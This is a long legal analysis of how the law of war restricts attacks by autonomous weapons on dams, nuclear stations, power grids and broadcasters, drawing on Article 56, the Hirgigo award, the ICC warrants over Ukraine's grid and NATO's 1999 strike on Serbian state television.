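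The requirement that support be "regular" can be hard to meet. In 1951, during the Korean War, US Navy aircraft struck the Hwachon dam because North Korea could use it to flood the valley in front of United Nations forces, or close its gates and lower the river so that North Korean troops could cross. Either use would go beyond the dam's normal function and directly support military operations. But it is hard to call one flood, or the threat of one, regular support. Had Article 56 existed and bound both sides, it might have prohibited the strike if a breach could have caused severe civilian losses downstream.

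The last condition, that an attack be the only feasible way, requires the attacker to look for alternatives. The attacker could issue a warning with a deadline, or cut only the lines and equipment that carry electricity to the military user. Cutting lines at a nuclear station is dangerous because the station needs outside electricity to run its cooling and safety systems, so an engineer has to establish which lines carry power out and which bring it in.

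Muthukumar worries that attackers will apply the exception too broadly, for instance by claiming in general terms that the enemy has militarised a site. He would require evidence specific to the facility and a written assessment, before the strike, of how radiation might escape and what the alternatives are. He would also put reactor cooling, spent-fuel cooling, containment and emergency power almost entirely off limits, and would favour temporary or reversible measures where they can achieve the same military effect. The treaty does not expressly require a written assessment, but an officer who cannot write one probably lacks the facts needed to justify using the exception.

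Even when a site loses its special protection, the attacker must take all practical precautions against a release of dangerous forces and comply with the proportionality rule. Zeith and Giorgou find it difficult to imagine that a strike causing uncontrolled radioactive contamination would be proportionate. They also cite the ICRC commentary for the view that only the highest levels of command should decide that a site has lost its protection.

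### Defensive weapons and the orange-circle sign

Parties must try to avoid placing military objectives near a protected site, but they may station weapons there solely to defend it. An enemy may not attack those weapons as long as they are suited only to repelling attacks on the site and are used only for that purpose. Schmitt adds that this immunity applies even if destroying the weapons would pose no risk to the dam or reactor.

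This rule creates a serious problem for an autonomous weapon that targets radars. An air-defence radar beside a nuclear station may match the target profile and be a military objective by nature, yet the attacker may not strike it if it serves only to defend the station. Its signal may be identical to that of the same model guarding an airfield. Its protection depends on how the defenders use the guns or missiles connected to it. They may fire at aircraft attacking the station, but not at aircraft flying over it on the way to another target. The ICRC commentary notes that the defenders themselves may find this hard to judge, and that in a combat zone an attacker will struggle to tell the site's guards from the surrounding forces.

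The defender faces the same problem if it automates its air defences. A system that engages every approaching aircraft could fire on one that was only passing, and the battery could then lose its immunity.

A party may mark a protected site with three bright orange circles in a row. The sign is optional, and an unmarked dam has the same protection as a marked one. Software that recognises the circles could use them as a reason to stop, but should never treat their absence as permission to strike. The parties can also agree on radio or electronic signals, which a weapon might detect more reliably than paint, and can exchange lists of sites and their locations. Such measures need preparation in peacetime. Belgium's Commission interministérielle de droit humanitaire (2004), a government advisory body, considered marking the country's sites and urged the state to settle the rules before any conflict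 began.

### States that Article 56 does not bind

Article 56 applies to the war between Russia and Ukraine, but not as a treaty rule between the United States and Iran, because neither has ratified the Protocol. Schmitt points out that even a coalition partner that has joined the Protocol is not bound by Article 56 when fighting a state that has not, though it may choose to follow the rule as policy.

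The United States has opposed the article for decades. Michael Matheson, a deputy legal adviser at the State Department, said in 1987 that the military foresaw many situations in international wars where it would need to destroy parts of a power grid, including nuclear and hydroelectric stations. The Defense Department's Law of War Manual maintains that position. The objection is somewhat persuasive for hydroelectric dams, which can supply a large share of a country's power. It is weaker for nuclear stations, because an attacker can often cut off their power elsewhere on the grid without risking a meltdown.

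When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol in 1998, it qualified its acceptance of Article 56. It said that it "cannot undertake to grant absolute protection" to installations that may contribute to the enemy's war effort. It undertook to take due precautions, and to attack such installations directly only with high-level authorisation.

Customary law demands less than Article 56. *Works and Installations Containing Dangerous Forces (Rule 42)*, a chapter in the ICRC's study of customary law (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, 2012), requires attackers to take "particular care" to avoid releasing dangerous forces and causing severe civilian losses. Schmitt thinks the ordinary targeting rules govern such attacks under custom, with extra caution because of what a breach could do. On that view, an American commander could lawfully weigh a foreseeable flood against a very large military advantage.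 In a war between parties to the Protocol, a commander whose state accepted Article 56 without qualification would have to call off the attack if the flood might cause severe civilian losses, unless one of the exceptions applied.

In civil wars, the relevant rule is Article 15 of Additional Protocol II, a companion treaty for larger internal conflicts. It prohibits attacks on the same three kinds of site, with no exception for military use. It does not mention nearby military objectives or the weapons guarding the site, so the ordinary rules cover those. An approval rule written for one kind of war therefore cannot be applied unchanged to the other.

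Individuals may also face prosecution. Article 85 of Protocol I lists grave breaches, the violations that count as war crimes. Schmitt describes a violation of Article 56 by a state party as a grave breach, without qualification. Zeith and Giorgou write more cautiously that attacking a nuclear station may be a war crime under certain conditions. They add that deliberately misusing the orange-circle sign can also be a grave breach.

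### Kakhovka and the strikes at nuclear sites

Early on 6 June 2023, the Kakhovka dam in southern Ukraine broke and flooded the land along the lower Dnipro. Russian authorities reported 59 deaths, while local health workers put the toll in the town of Oleshky alone at 200 to 300. Russian forces had held the dam since the early days of the invasion. Ukraine blames a particular Russian brigade, and many experts have concluded that Russian forces blew up the dam, but Russia denies it.

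Proving who did it would not settle whether Article 56 applied. The article restricts only "attacks", meaning acts of violence against the adversary. According to Schmitt, the drafters chose that word over "destruction" so that a state could still breach its own dam to block an invader. In February 2022, Ukrainian forces destroyed the Kozarovychi dam north of Kyiv to stop the Russian advance, flooding more than 2,800 hectares, including homes in two villages.

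Kakhovka lies between Kozarovychi and an ordinary air strike. If Russian forces blew up the dam, they destroyed enemy property that they controlled, and the water reached Ukrainian-held territory. *Study on Interpreting “Attack” on Protected Objects*, by Latsyba and Hryshko, examines how the word applies to the event. The case for calling it an attack is considerably stronger than at Kozarovychi, because the victims and the property were the adversary's.

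The breach also affected the Zaporizhzhia nuclear station upstream, which had relied on the dam's reservoir for cooling water. Muthukumar writes that damage to that water system, shelling, repeated losses of outside power and strain on staff have all worn down safety at the station. Destroying one protected site can therefore endanger another that the attacker did not target.

Reports by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations nuclear watchdog, are the best public record of strikes at nuclear sites, but they vary in what they establish. Some describe damage that the agency's own staff have seen. On 30 June 2026 drones hit a fire station in Enerhodar, the city where most staff of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant live. An IAEA team visited the next day and saw that damage to the building and several fire engines had largely disabled the station, which backs up the plant's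 own fire brigade. Xinhua's *Drone attacks damage fire station backing Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, says IAEA chief* (2026) reports these findings but names no attacker.

At other times the agency passes on what a government has told it. Two weeks later, a drone reportedly killed the Zaporizhzhia station's chief engineer near the site. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, called the attack unacceptable, but Xinhua's *IAEA condemns reported drone strike killing ZNPP chief engineer* (2026) shows that the agency's information came from Russia, which occupies the plant. In September the agency also relayed a report that a drone had hit a cooling tower at Russia's Kursk nuclear station, according to ANI's *IAEA condemns attacks on nuclear facilities after drone hits Kursk Nuclear Plant*. The reactor was running at the time, and its operation reportedly did not change.

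Grossi said in June 2026 that a building at Ukraine's new central store for used nuclear fuel, near Chernobyl, had suffered significant structural damage. World Nuclear News attributed the damage to a drone in its headline, *IAEA warning after drone hits used fuel facility near Chernobyl* (2026). A separate fuel store does not clearly count as a generating station, so this strike falls into the gap that Muthukumar wants to close.

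The damage at Bushehr, Iran's only operating nuclear power station, is disputed. Iran told the IAEA in March 2026 that a projectile had hit the grounds, and blamed the United States and Israel. Grossi said that a drone appeared to have caused the damage and that it did not seem very significant. AP's *What to know about Iran's Bushehr nuclear power plant* (2026) noted that no independent expert had seen the damage and that neither Iran nor Russia, whose technicians run the plant, had published pictures. Debris from intercepted missiles had also caused damage elsewhere in the region.

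The same pattern recurred in July. A provincial official said an American projectile had struck the plant's perimeter, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). A day later, Grossi said the agency had neither observed nor confirmed any attack on the plant, only attacks nearby, according to Today.Az's *IAEA* (2026). Press TV's *No enemy strike hit Bushehr nuclear plant; media claims unfounded* (2026), from Iran's own state broadcaster, then rejected an Al Jazeera report of damage.

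One cannot tell from a damaged wall whether someone aimed at it, missed another target or shot down a drone overhead. None of these accounts establishes whether a human or the weapon's software chose the point of impact, so they are evidence of the danger around nuclear sites but not of how autonomous weapons behave there.

### What sensors and exclusion zones can settle

A map can identify a protected site better than a sensor. Nuclear stations and large dams are fixed, and an attacker can load their coordinates into a weapon before activation. India and Pakistan exchange lists of their nuclear installations every year under an agreement not to attack them. Dykes and small dams are harder to identify from a map because dykes can run for kilometres and the map may omit some of these structures. Whoever approves the use of an autonomous weapon in a low-lying area needs a recent survey of the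 water defences there.

No sensor on a weapon can determine whether a strike might cause a release. A camera might show an intact reactor building while the station is running on its last backup generator. Sensors are even less able to establish whether the exceptions in paragraph 2 apply, because those depend on where the electricity goes, how much an operation relies on it, and whether cutting a line or issuing a warning would work instead.

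A coded exclusion zone, an area that the weapon's software prevents it from attacking, avoids these judgements by ruling out autonomous attacks near the site. It is a good safeguard for the reactor building, but Article 56 gives no distance for "vicinity", so somebody has to decide how far the zone extends. A zone that followed the fence at Zaporizhzhia would have left out the fire station in Enerhodar, as well as the transmission lines and pumps that cooling depends on. The people drawing the zone therefore need advice from nuclear engineers as well as weapons specialists.

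A wider zone will often include military targets. Bushehr has a naval base, an airport used by both civilians and the military, and air defences nearby. Article 56 does not forbid every attack on them. A small, accurate weapon might sink a patrol boat at the naval base with no foreseeable risk to the reactor, but the exclusion zone would block that strike as well as dangerous ones. A narrower zone would allow an autonomous attack on the boat, but it might also allow one on a radar that only defends the nuclear station.

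The wider zone is the better choice because it only marks where advance approval ends. A commander who wants to sink the patrol boat inside it can still seek strike approval from somebody who has checked the distance to the reactor, the effects of the weapon and the current state of the plant. This takes time, and an enemy may exploit the delay by moving forces into the zone. That enemy would probably breach its own duty to keep military objectives away from the site, but Article 56 would still bind the attacker.

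A drone that loses satellite navigation through jamming may cross the zone's boundary without detecting it, so it should be unable to strike until it has re-established its position. The zone should also restrict flight paths, because a drone flying to a lawful target 20 kilometres away can still crash into a reactor's power lines if air defences shoot it down.

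## Weighing an attack on a power plant or grid

Most power stations are neither nuclear nor part of a dam, so Article 56 does not protect them. Even if such a station is a military objective, the rules on proportionality and precautions can still prohibit the attack. Cutting the power to an air base may also stop the pumps that supply a city's water, and people far from the explosion may die as a result. The main legal dispute about attacks on electricity is how much of that harm the attacker has to count.

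### The Hirgigo award

On 28 May 2000, near the end of the war between Eritrea and Ethiopia, two Ethiopian jets dropped seven bombs on the Hirgigo power station, about ten kilometres from the Eritrean port of Massawa. Construction was complete, but engineers were still testing the station, which had only briefly supplied power to two cities. Eritrea claimed compensation, but the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission dismissed the claim by a majority in its *Partial Award* of December 2005. According to *Critiquing the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission’s Interpretation of the Rules* (Andemariam, Tesfalidet and Affa, 2025), this was the only one of the Commission's fifteen awards with a decision that was not unanimous.

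Ethiopia first argued that its pilots were flying to attack the port when they detected an air-defence site inside the station's perimeter, and that they got permission by radio to attack that site instead. The Commission did not accept this, because the bombs had fallen directly on the station, the only anti-aircraft guns were outside it, and the jets were already turning away when the guns opened fire. But a radar-hunting autonomous weapon could easily create the situation Ethiopia described, by striking a radar beside a power station that nobody had assessed in advance.

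The Commission therefore had to decide whether the station itself was a military objective. It thought power stations usually are, because a state at war needs electricity for communications, transport and industry. It made an exception for stations that are separate from the general grid and supply only hospitals or other users with no effect on the war. Eritrea replied that its armed forces had their own generators, and that its Defence Ministry used no more than four per cent of the country's non-military power supply. The majority looked instead at Massawa, whose port and naval base were military objectives. An Eritrean electricity official had testified that the plant supplying the town, at Grar, was "on its last legs". The majority concluded that Hirgigo was intended to replace it, and that this purpose made Hirgigo a military objective.

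The majority of the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission found that the attack offered a military advantage, partly because a large new power plant was valuable to a naval port and partly because losing it would put economic pressure on Eritrea to end the war. Just Security, like the International Law Association's study group, rejects the economic argument as political. The argument about the port is sounder, but the majority never established how much electricity the naval base needed or how long the base could manage without it.

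Hans van Houtte, the Commission's president, disagreed with the result. He accepted that the port was a military objective, but he thought Ethiopia had not shown how the station would contribute to military action or what its loss would achieve. He thought the attacking party had to prove both points, and he found Ethiopia's argument that a power cut would disrupt Eritrea's military offices in Massawa too general.

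The majority and Van Houtte also differed on proportionality. The majority dealt with it in a footnote, reasoning that Eritrea had not alleged any civilian casualties from the air strike and that the station was a military objective, so damage to it did not count as damage to a civilian object. Van Houtte concluded that the attack was disproportionate. He counted the benefits that civilians expected from the station and the cost and time of repairing it. He also noted that Ethiopia never bombed the port or the Grar plant, which was actually supplying the port with power.

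The footnote is weak authority for leaving out the effects of a power cut. Hirgigo was not yet in regular operation, and the award records no claim that anyone died for lack of its electricity, so the Commission did not have to decide a case in which a city already relied on the station. Van Houtte's view also has a weakness, because the proportionality rule covers death, injury and damage, and a benefit that civilians have not yet received is difficult to fit into any of these.

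Van Houtte's point about planning is more persuasive. Ethiopia told the Commission that it had not planned to bomb Hirgigo, and he reasoned that it therefore could not have weighed the civilian harm beforehand, which Article 57 requires. If a commander activates an autonomous weapon without having considered a particular power station in its search area, and the weapon strikes that station, the commander could not have weighed the civilian harm beforehand either.

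### The arrest warrants over Ukraine's grid

The International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals for war crimes and other grave crimes, has since applied proportionality to attacks on a working grid. On 5 March 2024, its judges issued warrants for two Russian commanders (Cyprus Mail, *ICC issues arrest warrants for two Russian commanders*, 2024). *Statement by Prosecutor Karim A.A. Khan KC* (Khan, 2024) identified them as Sergei Kobylash, who had led Russia's long-range aviation, and Viktor Sokolov, who had led its Black Sea Fleet. In June, the judges also issued warrants for Sergei Shoigu, defence minister at the time of the strikes, and Valery Gerasimov, chief of the general staff.

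All four men face the same three charges over missile strikes on many power plants and substations between October 2022 and March 2023. Two are the war crimes of directing attacks at civilian objects and causing excessive incidental harm. The third is the crime against humanity of inhumane acts, which covers intentionally causing great suffering or serious injury to body or health. According to the ICC's *Situation in Ukraine* (2024), the judges found reasonable grounds to believe that Shoigu and Gerasimov had committed the crimes jointly or through others, had ordered them, or had failed to control their forces properly.

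The first two charges work as alternatives. The judges found reasonable grounds to believe that the strikes were aimed at civilian objects, and that even for installations that may have been military objectives, the expected civilian harm would have been "clearly excessive" compared with the anticipated military advantage. The prosecution can therefore succeed without proving that every substation was civilian. A defendant who shows that one substation powered an army headquarters would still face the charge of causing excessive harm to the civilians who relied on it.

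The judges needed only reasonable grounds to issue the arrest warrants. A conviction would require much more, and Russia rejects the court's jurisdiction. The contents of the warrants are secret, so outsiders cannot see what military advantage the judges assumed or which kinds of civilian harm they counted. A missile that hits a substation will often kill few people outright, so the finding probably depends on the effects of losing power, although the public text does not make this explicit.

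The judges also used a higher threshold than the one an attacker must observe. Additional Protocol I prohibits an attack if the expected harm would be excessive, even if it would not be clearly excessive. A commander could therefore break the law of war without meeting the threshold for this criminal charge.

### Attacks on electricity in 2025 and 2026

Russia has intensified its attacks on Ukraine's grid since the period covered by the warrants. In one attack during the winter of 2025–26, it used more than 400 drones and about 40 missiles. They hit two thermal power stations in western Ukraine, along with substations and important transmission lines, according to Reporter.gr's *Νέα ρωσικά πλήγματα στις ενεργειακές υποδομές της Ουκρανίας*. Ukraine imposed emergency power cuts across the country and asked Poland for electricity.

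Temperatures in Kyiv fell to around minus 20°C that winter. Russia said it was hitting facilities that supported Ukraine's armed forces and military industry, according to The Independent's *Ukraine says Russia is illegally targeting the power grid*. The same article cites the ICRC's view that parts of an energy system that provide essential services to civilians are in principle civilian objects. An independent UN commission later found that the attacks were war crimes and crimes against humanity and had left millions of people without heat, electricity, water and gas, according to UA.News' *The UN has called Russia's attacks on Ukraine's energy infrastructure crimes*.

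The attacks grew again in autumn 2026. On 3 November, Russia struck energy facilities in ten regions and stopped generation at three thermal power stations, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Russia unleashes biggest mass attack on Ukraine's energy this year*. Four days later, strikes damaged the lines that carry electricity from nuclear power stations to Kyiv. UNN's *Massive Russian strike damaged transmission networks from NPPs* (2026) reported disruption to the capital's electricity, water and heating.

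The effect of hitting one part of a grid can be hard to predict. On 20 November, Russia struck a 750-kilovolt substation in western Ukraine that connects two nuclear and two thermal power stations to the region and carries imports from the European Union. The Kyiv Independent's *Russia targets Europe's largest substation in mass energy attack on Ukraine* called it one of the most critical points in the network. Nuclear stations had to reduce output, and parts of Kyiv and ten regions were without electricity after the night's attacks. Yet an energy analyst told the newspaper that he did not currently see a significant effect from the substation strike, and that even heavy damage would not critically reduce imports. The same damage might matter much more a week later if other lines had failed by then.

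The purpose of an attack on the grid can matter as much as its effects. Journalists at Radio Svoboda obtained a copy of what they described as a Russian plan, with calculations of how many missiles, drones and bombs it would take to cut major cities off from electricity, heating, water and sewage services. EMPR's *Russian Drones Massively Attack Energy Facilities in Several Regions, Ukrenergo Says* notes that the copy came from sources in Ukraine's defence forces and was missing pages. If the document is genuine, it badly weakens Russia's justification for such attacks, since making a city unliveable is not a military advantage.

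Just Security reports that American strikes in 2026 hit Iranian energy sites, and that Iran attacked power and desalination plants in Kuwait. Kuwait gets roughly 90 per cent of its drinking water from desalination, so an attacker there should foresee that a long power cut could lead to a water shortage.

### Which indirect effects count

These water shortages and heating failures are indirect effects, meaning harm caused by the loss of what the object supplied. The ICRC says an attacker must count all such harm that is reasonably foreseeable when planning the attack and activating the weapon. The attack must cause the harm, but the ICRC sets no limit on how far away or how much later it can occur.

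On the ICRC's reading, incidental harm would include patients who die when a hospital's generators run out of fuel, residents who freeze in unheated flats, and people who become seriously ill from contaminated water. Water pipes that freeze and burst could count as damage. Lesser hardships, such as an evening without television or a week's lost wages, do not count as incidental harm. Fear and misery are harder to include, although the charge of inhumane acts in the Ukraine warrants covers great suffering.

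How far ahead attackers must look depends on what they can foresee. If a hospital has fuel for three days and repairs will take a month, deaths in the second week are easy to predict. Deaths two years later, because factories closed and families became poorer, are much harder to connect to one strike. The foreseeable deaths may come sooner in winter, and a large stock of spare transformers may prevent many of them.

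An attacker could object that most of this harm depends on other people's decisions. The defending government might give its remaining fuel to the army instead of the hospitals, for example, or fail to repair the grid quickly. That is a good reason to discount harm that depends on several unlikely decisions, but not to discount the loss of water when the pumps have no other source of power, because then the water stops unless somebody acts to prevent it.

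Counting indirect effects might also reward a government for connecting its military bases to the same power lines as its hospitals. This is a drawback of the rule, but the attacker can still strike the base itself or the equipment that supplies only the base, and a large enough military advantage can justify some civilian harm.

The treaty's wording supports the ICRC's position. Under the Protocol, military advantage must be "concrete and direct", but civilian harm need only be expected. An attacker who knows the grid well enough to predict that an air base will lose power can usually also find out which waterworks will lose it, which is a practical reason to count both effects.

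When the ICC issued a warrant for the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, its judges found that cutting electricity and reducing fuel had severely affected Gaza's water supply and its hospitals' ability to provide care. Dawn's *When do attacks on civilian installations amount to war crimes?* quotes the finding and notes that Israel denies war crimes. The finding supports the link between electricity, water and medical care. But it concerned depriving civilians of objects indispensable to their survival, not a disproportionate attack, so it does not settle how an attacker must weigh such harm against a military advantage.

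Article 54 of the Protocol separately prohibits attacking the water supply itself in order to deny it to civilians. The Claims Commission applied the customary version of this rule in the same award as Hirgigo, and found that Ethiopia had broken it by bombing the Harsile reservoir twice, even though the bombs did not damage the reservoir. According to Just Security, Article 54 has limited exceptions for objects that directly support military action, but these do not allow an attack that could be expected to cause starvation or force people to move for lack of food or water. The United States accepts the ban on starving civilians but does not consider every part of the article customary law.

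The article's examples include drinking water installations but not power stations. The list is not complete, however, and the judges in the Netanyahu case included electricity among the objects indispensable to survival. Bombing a power station to stop the waterworks has much the same purpose as bombing the waterworks, so it would be unwise to rely on the omission of power stations from the list.

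### A worked example

In this invented example, a gas-fired power station sends 40 of its 1,000 megawatts to a military air base and the rest to a city. The base has enough generator fuel for ten days, the city's hospitals have enough for three, and its waterworks has enough for one, and none of them can get more.

The base uses only 4 per cent of the station's output, but a dual-use object can be a military objective even if the military uses a small share of it. The length of the power cut matters more, because the base loses power only from the eleventh day. A cut of *D* days therefore denies it *D* − 10 days of electricity, or none if *D* is ten or less.

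| Length of the power cut | Days the base has no power | Days the waterworks has no power | Days the hospitals have no power |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 days | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 10 days | 0 | 9 | 7 |
| 30 days | 20 | 29 | 27 |
| 90 days | 80 | 89 | 87 |

During a three-day cut, the base still has power from its generators, but it uses up three days of fuel. That could help an attacker who planned to cut the power again soon afterwards. Without such a plan, the attack offers no definite military advantage, so the station is not a military objective at that time. The attack is therefore unlawful regardless of proportionality, even though it is the mildest in the table.

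A ninety-day cut leaves the city without its supply for the full ninety days and the base without power for up to eighty, because the base has ten days of fuel. The base could shorten its outage by rationing. If it halves its consumption, the fuel lasts twenty days and the base is without power for seventy. The military value of the cut also depends on when the attacker needs the base out of action. If that is only during an offensive that ends on day thirty, at most twenty of the eighty days help.

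In this case the station can be a military objective, because losing power for weeks might well stop aircraft from flying. But the attacker should also expect a city to go without running water and working hospitals for nearly three months. In winter, or in a city that people cannot easily leave, that would probably cause many deaths. Only an exceptional military advantage would justify this, and disrupting one air base is unlikely to provide it.

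Proportionality compares deaths, injuries and damage with military advantage, and neither depends simply on the amount of electricity lost. Over ninety days the city would lose about 2.07 million megawatt-hours and the base 76,800, a ratio of 27 to 1. But forty megawatts could run the radar and repair shops that support a major air campaign, while much of the city's share might go to offices and street lighting.

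The result could change if the city had another source of power. Suppose the grid operator can import 960 MW within a day of the strike. Few civilians would then be in danger, but the operator might also send some of that power to the base, and the attack would then achieve little. The attacker gains an advantage with little harm to civilians only if the replacement power reaches the city and not the base, which depends on how the grid connects them and what its operators decide.

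### Choosing another target

Even a proportionate attack on the station may be unlawful if a less harmful one would work. Under Article 57(3), an attacker who can choose between several military objectives for a similar military advantage must choose the one whose attack is likely to endanger civilian lives and civilian objects least. Van Houtte reasoned similarly about Hirgigo, noting that Ethiopia had not attacked the port or the Grar plant.

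In the example, the attacker could instead strike the line that runs only to the air base. If engineers can repair it in two days, the base will run on its generators until then, and a single strike will gain the attacker nothing. The attacker could also destroy the transformer at the base. If replacing it takes sixty days, the base will have no power for the last fifty, after its generators run out of fuel, and the city will keep its supply. If the attacker also destroys the generators' fuel, the base will have no power for all sixty days.

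The sixty days are fewer than the eighty the attacker could hope for from destroying the station, but they begin at once. For an offensive that starts tomorrow and lasts a month, the transformer and the fuel are better military targets and less harmful to attack. Article 57(3) would then require the attacker to choose them over the station if it can reach them. In a ninety-day siege, the attacker could argue that the two options do not offer similar military advantages, but the harm to the city might still make the attack on the station disproportionate.

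The rule applies only when a choice is possible, and strong air defences around the base may make both alternatives impractical. The fuel store also needs its own assessment, because a target inside a military base may not be safer for civilians than one outside it. Burning fuel could endanger nearby homes.

The ICRC argues that using an autonomous weapon does not excuse an attacker from precautions that would have been feasible with another weapon. Before cutting a city's power, an attacker might be able to warn the authorities, so that hospitals can move patients and the waterworks can fill its tanks. If an effective warning is impossible because nobody knows which station an autonomous weapon will strike or when, the attacker may have to use a different weapon.

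Several strikes on one grid are harder to weigh than one, because each can change the effects of the next. A city with three substations might keep its water running after losing one but not after losing two. A person assessing each strike separately might judge both proportionate, and an autonomous swarm searching for substations could carry out both within minutes. According to the ICRC, a commander may count the advantage of a coordinated attack as a whole only if the strikes are related, for example because they all help defeat one air-defence system. A commander who relies on the combined advantage should also count the combined civilian harm.

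### Facts that a weapon's sensors cannot supply

A weapon's sensors could do part of this work. A camera can recognise a power station's turbine hall and chimneys, and an infrared sensor may show whether the station is running. But somebody has to use grid data, engineers or intelligence sources to find out how the station's output is divided between the base and the city, and whether the grid could supply either by another route.

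The base's fuel stock determines whether a power cut has any military effect in the first ten days, but the fuel may be in tanks that the weapon's sensors cannot see into. The length of the cut depends on spare parts and repair crews. The civilian harm depends on how much fuel hospitals and waterworks have, the weather over the coming weeks and whether residents can leave. A camera on a drone approaching the station cannot observe most of this, however accurate its software.

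Staff could collect the figures and load them into the weapon before launch. That might help a human planner, but the decision would still require legal judgement. The ICRC notes that identifying military objectives under the law requires value judgements that cannot be reduced entirely to a formula. So does assessing proportionality, since there is no agreed number of expected deaths that stopping military flights for a month can justify. A programmer who wrote such a number into the software would be making that judgement without knowing what the attacker would gain from a particular strike.

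The figures also go out of date. During the November attacks, Ukraine's energy ministry warned that the electricity supply could change several times an hour. Other facts, such as the time it takes to replace a turbine, change much more slowly, so staff can prepare part of the assessment in advance. But a person still has to use the current facts to decide whether to attack this station now, so the attack needs strike approval. If a convoy reached the air base overnight with another eighty days of fuel, the base would have enough to last through a ninety-day power cut, and that person would have to call off the attack.

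## Weighing an attack on a broadcaster

The hardest part of assessing an attack on a television or radio station is often deciding whether the station is a military objective at all, whereas for a power station it is usually predicting how a blackout will affect civilians. A broadcaster may relay orders to troops, keep up civilian morale, spread propaganda or incite atrocities, sometimes all with the same equipment on the same evening. Relaying military signals can make the station a military objective. The main published assessments reject or doubt morale and propaganda as grounds for treating it as one, and incitement does not fit neatly within the treaty's wording.

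### NATO's strike on Radio Television of Serbia

NATO deliberately bombed the Belgrade headquarters of Radio Television of Serbia (RTS), the state broadcaster, at 2.20 a.m. on 23 April 1999, during the Kosovo air campaign. At least 120 civilians were working in the building, according to Amnesty International's *“Collateral Damage” or Unlawful Killings?* (2000), and at least 16 of them died. The dead included technicians, doormen and a makeup artist, as the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Chief of Serb State TV Gets Prison* reports. RTS was back on the air about three hours later.

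NATO gave several reasons. On the day of the strike, a spokesman said that the attack would disrupt the national command network and weaken the propaganda apparatus, and that the building housed a large satellite dish. Four days later, officials described Yugoslavia's communications as one interconnected system with more than 100 radio relay sites, in which the civilian and military parts carried each other's traffic. The British prime minister, Tony Blair, defended the strike by saying that the media kept President Slobodan Milošević in power.

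Two weeks before the strike, a NATO officer had said that Serbian television could become acceptable if it carried six hours of uncensored Western news a day. This offer is hard to reconcile with a military reason for the strike, because a transmitter that relayed orders to troops could still do so if it also carried Western news.

NATO also changed its explanation after the strike. It first told Amnesty International that RTS facilities were relaying signals for the army and special police. At a meeting in Brussels in February 2000, NATO officials said that this referred to other RTS sites. They said that NATO had bombed the headquarters because it was a propaganda organ, and that propaganda directly supports military action. The US Defense Department's review of the campaign described the studios as a propaganda facility and did not mention a relay.

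Public accounts do not name the person who gave final approval for the target. General Wesley Clark, NATO's commander in Europe, later said that "the political leadership agreed with us". But Amnesty International cites reports that French objections had delayed an attack planned for 12 April, and that Britain refused to take part because its lawyers thought the target unlawful. A NATO official told Amnesty that one member state had judged the station a legitimate target, without saying which. If these accounts are right, NATO did not follow its stated practice of not passing a target that one member had rejected on legal grounds to another.

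According to an American statement, allied leaders agreed at their Washington summit on 23 April to add media to the target list. When the bombs fell in Belgrade, it was still the evening of 22 April in Washington, so that decision cannot have authorised the strike.

### The review committee and its critics

The prosecutor of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) had a committee review the campaign, and its *Final Report to the Prosecutor* came out in June 2000. The committee found the attack legally acceptable insofar as NATO was trying to disrupt the military communications network. If stopping propaganda was the only reason, it considered the legal basis "more debatable", because demoralising the population and weakening support for the government were unlikely to offer a concrete and direct military advantage.

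The committee then accepted that propaganda had been a secondary aim. It described NATO's primary goal as disabling the military command system and destroying the "nerve system and apparatus" that kept Milošević in power. Removing a leader's hold on power is a political gain, much like the economic pressure that the Claims Commission counted at Hirgigo, so this wording brings back the problem that the committee had just identified. Elsewhere, the committee wrote that a station may qualify if it keeps a "war-monger" in power and so prolongs the war. *International Humanitarian Law and Propaganda* (2025), an article on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, concludes that this exception will almost never apply, because the station must still meet both parts of the ordinary test.

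The committee's finding on military communications also depends on facts it did not establish. The committee worked entirely from documents and, according to CBS News (2000), had not interviewed the people who directed or carried out the bombing. It quoted NATO's statement about relay stations but not the later explanation that the statement referred to other sites, although both appear in an Amnesty International report that the committee cited. The committee's reasoning therefore supports attacking a station that relays military signals, but it is poor evidence that the RTS headquarters relayed them.

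The committee called the death toll "unfortunately high" but not clearly disproportionate. It weighed the deaths against the military advantage of attacking the whole command network, because NATO also struck relay towers that night, as well as transformer stations supplying the air-defence system. Amnesty International weighed them against the loss of about three hours of night-time television. Clark acknowledged that NATO had known Serbian television could broadcast in other ways.

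The committee's comparison works only if the headquarters was part of the military network. If the studio carried no military traffic, the relay towers' importance could not justify killing the people who worked in the studio.

Amnesty International concluded that the headquarters was a civilian object and that the strike was a war crime. It cited George Aldrich, who had led the American delegation in the negotiations on Additional Protocol I. He doubted that spreading propaganda to civilians, even blatant lies about the war, could count as an effective contribution to military action. Amnesty also quoted British doctrine, under which civilian morale is not a legitimate target.

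The prosecutor, Carla Del Ponte, accepted the committee's recommendation not to investigate. According to IWPR, a journalism organisation, she told Amnesty International that the tribunal had more experienced experts and perhaps more information, and that prosecutors needed evidence that would stand up beyond reasonable doubt. The need for such evidence is a good reason not to indict anyone, but a weaker reason not to investigate, since prosecutors investigate to find evidence. The committee's own minimum for an investigation was credible information tending to show a crime, although it noted that a prosecutor could ask for more. Any advantage the tribunal had in information was also limited, because most of the material the committee reviewed was already public.

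No international court has ruled on whether the strike was lawful. Six Belgrade residents, including relatives of the dead, took 17 European members of NATO to the European Court of Human Rights. In December 2001, its Grand Chamber unanimously refused to hear the case (Schorkopf, 2002, *Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights Finds Yugoslavian Bombing*). The judges held in *Bankovic and Others v. Belgium and 16 Other States* (2001) that the applicants had not been within those states' jurisdiction. The case therefore neither supports nor undermines the committee's reasoning about military objectives.

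### Military signals, morale, propaganda and incitement

A station that relays military signals can be a military objective because of that use, even if it mostly broadcasts civilian programmes such as football. The attacker needs current evidence of the military traffic, such as intercepted messages or information from somebody who knows the network. Destroying the station, like destroying an internet router, may gain the attacker nothing if the army using it can switch to another relay at once.

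Supporters of attacks on broadcasters sometimes cite a list of military objectives, drafted by the ICRC in 1956, that included television and radio stations. Amnesty International points out that the French text limited this entry to stations of fundamental military importance, while a stray semicolon in the English text made it look like a general permission to attack stations. States later dropped the idea of a fixed list and adopted the test in Article 52(2).

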